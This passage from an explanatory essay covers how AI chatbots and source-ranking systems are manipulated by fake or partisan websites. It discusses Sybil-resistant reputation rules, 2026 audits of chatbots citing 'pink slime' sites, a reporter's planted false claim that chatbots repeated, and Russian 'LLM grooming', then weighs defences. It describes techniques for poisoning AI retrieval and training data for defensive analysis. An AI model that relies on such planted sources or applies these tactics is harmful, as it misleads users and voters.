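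He concluded that large systems can't realistically avoid these problems without an authority. Many already depend on one implicitly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates them.

An AI that counts websites is in the same position, because the domain name system gives each site a unique name without ensuring that the sites have different owners.

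### Why treating everyone alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied rules that calculate reputations from who endorses whom. They called a rule symmetric if it ignores names, so that swapping two sources' names would only swap their scores. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), they proved that no symmetric rule resists Sybil attacks, which use false names to gain reputation, but that some asymmetric rules do. The theorem excludes trivial rules, such as giving everyone the same score.

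An attacker can gain trust by copying a network of real sites. Suppose five real sites link to one another, and the most trusted has 40% of the total trust. The attacker creates five fake sites with the same pattern of links. A rule that ignores the sites' names must treat the two networks alike, so the most trusted real site and its copy now get 20% each. With nine copies of the network, the attacker holds 90% of the trust.

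An asymmetric rule measures trust outwards from a chosen party, as TrustRank does from its hand-picked pages. The attacker's replicas get no trust because no real site links to them. To gain any, the attacker has to win endorsements from real sites, which is harder than inventing fake sites.

Max-flow, an asymmetric rule, treats each endorsement as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores a source by how much trust can flow to it from the starting point. If an attacker's only real endorsement has a capacity of 3, none of the attacker's fake sources can score above 3, however strongly they endorse one another. But as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, many fakes can still gain together. A hundred could score 3 each, or 300 in total. An AI that adds up its sources' scores would need to make all the fakes share the same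 3 units.

DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008) argue in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the builder can avoid naming a trusted source, even though the theorem seems to require one. They prove that people can manipulate any rule that gives each source one score for everybody, if the rule makes any use of other people's opinions. But a rule can instead calculate separate scores for each user, starting from the people that user already trusts. In their simplest version, anyone whom a trusted person trusts is also trusted, so strangers can't change the result by endorsing one another.

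They compare this with buying a car. If nine dealers you don't trust all recommend the same gas guzzler, they won't persuade you, but if a tenth dealer is your brother, his opinion counts. They suggest that eBay could apply the idea by calculating sellers' ratings separately for each user who logs in.

Somebody has to break the tie between a real network and its replica, and if they do it by naming a trusted source, the AI inherits their trust in that source. The AI can avoid this by checking how well each source forecast the answers to questions that have since been settled. The theorem doesn't rule out this check, because it covers only rules based on endorsements alone. The check can separate the two networks because copying every link in the real one doesn't make the replica's own forecasts come true.

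False names can still help a forecaster cheat. Someone with 1,024 websites can publish every possible combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so one site is certain to get all ten right. Each extra question doubles the number of sites the cheat needs. Twenty questions would take more than a million sites, and 100 would take an impossible number. A long record on hard questions is harder to fake with false names than any count of endorsements, and the builder can use it without favouring anyone.

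### The cost to honest outsiders

Rules that start from a trusted party can penalize honest sources far from it. SybilGuard and similar systems assume that honest people are well connected to one another and have few links to fakes. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four of these systems on an artificial network of two 256-member communities with only a few links between them. All four ranked the trusted member's community first and had little basis for telling honest members of the other community from fakes.

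Viswanath and colleagues also found that attackers could do much better by choosing carefully whom to link to. So if a builder started a news ranking from a famous American newspaper, an honest Hindi website might rank no higher than a fake one, and a fake site with one well-placed American link might rank above both.

### Partisan sites that pose as local news

The US midterm elections of 2026 tested how well chatbots handle partisan websites that imitate independent local newspapers and don't reveal who pays for them. Americans call these sites "pink slime", after a processed meat paste. *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reports that NewsGuard counted 1,179 such sites, more than the 937 daily newspapers that Northwestern University says still operate in the United States.

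On 25 September 2026, Politico published an audit in which NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan news site. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, with Claude at 50% and Gemini at 41.7%. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. Only one answer described a cited site as partisan.

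NewsGuard based its questions on subjects that twelve of these sites had recently covered, so the audit doesn't show how often chatbots cite them on elections in general. Each chatbot's percentages are also based on only 24 answers, too few to rank chatbots with similar results. NewsGuard has a commercial interest too, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But the choice of questions had little effect on whether chatbots included warnings, and readers needed those warnings to know whose claims they were reading.

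Half of the twelve sites leaned left and half leaned right, but the left-leaning ones appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often. If that explains the gap, the chatbots were favoring sources that published more.

Readers could tell little from the outlets' names. A political group called American Independent Media ran the Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation ran the Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, which reported on both, had to explain that it had no connection with the Alaska Independent.

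A month later NPR tested the network that includes the Kalamazoo Beacon, the site with 16 stories about a single candidate. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the digital security firm VisionHeight traced 37 sites to what seems to be one operator. Ten of them imitate local papers, and each promotes one Democrat running for the House of Representatives. Another ten publish opinion articles about the same ten people, and five more include them in roundups. The other twelve cover politics in particular states. One candidate can therefore seem to have support from several publications.

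NPR asked 37 questions about the ten races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and 17 of those cited an imitation local paper. It also cited the network every time NPR asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots often vary their answers. But Bot Mutiny reports that NPR repeated one question five times after OpenAI had replied to NPR's enquiry, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

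Scoring accuracy might not catch these sites. Most of the network's articles link to evidence such as congressional voting records and mainstream news reports. If all 16 of the Beacon's stories were accurate, Jøsang and Ismail's rule would put its reliability at 94%. The site could still mislead readers by leaving out the other candidates, who appeared rarely and briefly across the network.

### Writing pages for AI systems

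Companies have long tried to rise in search results, and many now also try to get into AI answers, which is called generative engine optimisation. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 paper, which reported that techniques such as adding citations, quotations and statistics could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. These features are also signs of careful writing, but they become poor evidence of it when people add them to gain visibility.

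A hospital that rewrites its advice so that a chatbot can find it isn't necessarily being dishonest, and may be helping patients. But BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes consultants who place flattering blog posts on many sites so that their clients turn up in chatbots' recommendations. The BBC found examples involving cannabis gummies, hair transplant clinics and companies that sell gold as a pension investment.

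In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that it can take little work to get AI systems to repeat a false claim. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship he had made up. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

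Germain chose a subject that nobody else had written about. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for it is a flat line. Researchers call this lack of information a data void, and NPR cites early research suggesting that chatbots use questionable sources more often when they have few credible ones to choose from. An AI can't compare sources when there is only one, but it could still notice that the only evidence for Germain's title came from Germain, and tell the user.

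Voids may also explain part of what happened in Michigan, where few reporters cover city council races. Chatbots will probably keep running into voids. Google says about 15% of searches in 2025 were ones nobody had made before, according to BGR.

BGR also cites a December 2025 study in which the marketing company Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for recommendations. ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time, and nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts it cited had been updated that year. BGR concludes that recency mattered most. Recency would be easy to fake, but the 80% figure doesn't show that it mattered most unless we also know how many of the posts ChatGPT ignored were just as recent.

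### State propaganda and the Pravda network

Governments have tried something similar on a larger scale. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 sites that posed as local newspapers and served Russian interests. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their responses.

The next year NewsGuard studied a different operation, a Moscow-based network called Pravda (Russian for "truth"). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network's aim as influencing chatbots rather than persuading readers directly. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

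The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls this "LLM grooming". The propaganda could end up in training text as well as in search results. A builder can remove a bad site from a search index in minutes, but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it.

NewsGuard itself helped produce the best evidence against the more alarming accounts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, the two organisations wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot corrected that mistake, and overall they rebutted the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

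NPR then compared chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a failure when an AI answer didn't challenge the falsehood at all, or when the relevant links on the first page of search results offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results failed more often than either. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to rebut most of the false stories. For the most part, AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates.

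Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The questions were also all in English. NPR mentions research in *Nature* which found that models answered more favourably about China's government when asked in Chinese, so the same test in another language might have produced worse results.

These results fit with the election audits if chatbots do well when accurate reports are available and the falsehood is clear. Journalists around the world had covered the monastery, but some local candidates had almost no independent coverage. The Beacon also didn't need to publish anything false, so a chatbot might have found nothing to rebut. A builder who tests only whether an AI repeats falsehoods will miss this kind of influence.

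### Tracing reports to their origin

An AI can counter false agreement directly by finding out which reports share an origin. The operator of the 37 sites set them all up on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. An AI that checked the registration records could have counted the whole network as one source.

An operator can keep registration dates from linking its sites by registering them over several months. Shared errors would still reveal some copies, but not accurate ones. A rule that groups sites by such clues will also group honest ones, such as the sites of a local newspaper chain that launches them all in one afternoon. The AI should count an agency story once however many of the chain's papers print it, but it shouldn't count two reporters in different towns as one witness just because they have the same employer.

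An AI that traces each claim to its evidence is harder to fool. NPR's August test included a question about an online petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT said the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Reposts of that number would not have been further evidence for it. In the Michigan race, an AI could have read the voting records the Beacon linked to, instead of relying on the Beacon itself, and looked up the other candidates' records.

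An AI that can't identify a site's owner can at least say so. This doesn't require its builders to judge the site's credibility, but it may make readers suspicious of an honest anonymous blogger.

### Making identities expensive

Builders can also try to make each false name require money or effort. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the subject and found that about half either recommended certification by a trusted authority or described the problem without solving it. The others used nine strategies.

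Tests of wealth or computing power have the same weakness as deposits, because they favour whoever has the most of either. United Daily News reports that the networks run by One Nation and American Independent spent at least $801,500 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the first eight months of 2026. That would have paid for 80 identities at $10,000 each.

Proof of personhood avoids this by giving each person one identity. Its simplest form is a "pseudonym party", where everyone in the scheme turns up in person at the same time and collects a single token. Nobody can attend two parties at once, which satisfies Douceur's condition that everyone take the test at the same moment. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* also mentions non-transferable tokens, which would stop people from selling a good reputation to a propagandist.

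These schemes limit how many names one person can hold, but a well-funded campaign can pay 37 people for the use of their names. The schemes also suit individual raters better than news outlets, which may have one staff member or hundreds. Honest newcomers, already at a disadvantage because other people can easily create new identities, would face another obstacle.

### Random audits

A source can't prepare for a check if it doesn't know which of its claims the AI will examine. If the AI checks a random 10% of claims, it has a 65% chance of checking at least one of a site's ten false claims. If it checks 2%, the chance falls to 18%.

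Choosing claims in proportion to their readership also makes easy claims less useful to a site that wants to look accurate. Suppose the site with 190 correct weather and sports items and ten false election stories gets 100 readers for each correct item and 10,000 for each false story. If the AI picks claims at random, about 5% of those it checks will be false. If it weights each claim by its number of readers, about 84% will be. The site can't hide its falsehoods among items that hardly anybody reads, although it could try to buy fake readers for those items.

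Audits work only on claims that somebody can check, and they don't deter a source that can return under a new name the next day. They can also come too late when a source behaves well for years in order to deceive people once. DeFigueiredo and colleagues describe a way to limit that damage. A shopper who has saved $30 on each of three pairs of shoes from an unknown seller can lose $70 on a fourth pair and still be $20 ahead. Similarly, an AI could rely on a source with a short record for a museum's opening time, but not for whether a bank is about to fail.

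### Secret rules and the right to object

A source can't easily game a trust signal it doesn't know about, so some reputation systems keep their methods secret. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) writes that many such systems survive only by hiding their algorithms, avoiding high-stakes uses, or using outside information to spot cheats. He compares this with cryptography before it had a proper theory. Modern codes stay secure even when everyone knows the method, as long as the key remains secret. Christiano proposes a reputation system that also has a mathematical guarantee, but most systems in use have nothing comparable.

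NPR's results give some support to keeping ranking methods secret. Gemini cited none of the fake local papers. Google told NPR that its AI features rely on its search engine's ranking systems, which try to block spam, and Google doesn't publish in detail how those systems work. But Bot Mutiny reports that in early October at least one of the network's sites had appeared on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Google said it had found a policy violation and acted on it.

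A secret rule harms the honest sources it excludes by mistake, since they can't challenge a rule they can't see. Secrecy also removes the main protection published rules offer against the builder's own opinions, because nobody outside can check whether the builder has favoured its friends. Former employees can also reveal the rules, and a determined operator can work out much of them by publishing many pages and watching which get cited.

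A builder can publish how it scores accuracy, how it picks claims for audit and how much weight each source gets, while keeping the claims it will check secret until the audit is over. Examiners do the same when they publish a syllabus but not the questions. To avoid choosing convenient claims, the builder could commit in advance to a random draw, much as Foresight Arena makes forecasters commit to their answers.

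The clues that reveal common ownership are harder to publish, because operators would stop leaving them. A builder could keep these clues secret for a limited time, tell each affected site that it has been grouped with others, and let an independent reviewer see the evidence if the site appeals. The site would still have to trust the reviewer, but its appeal would no longer depend on the builder.
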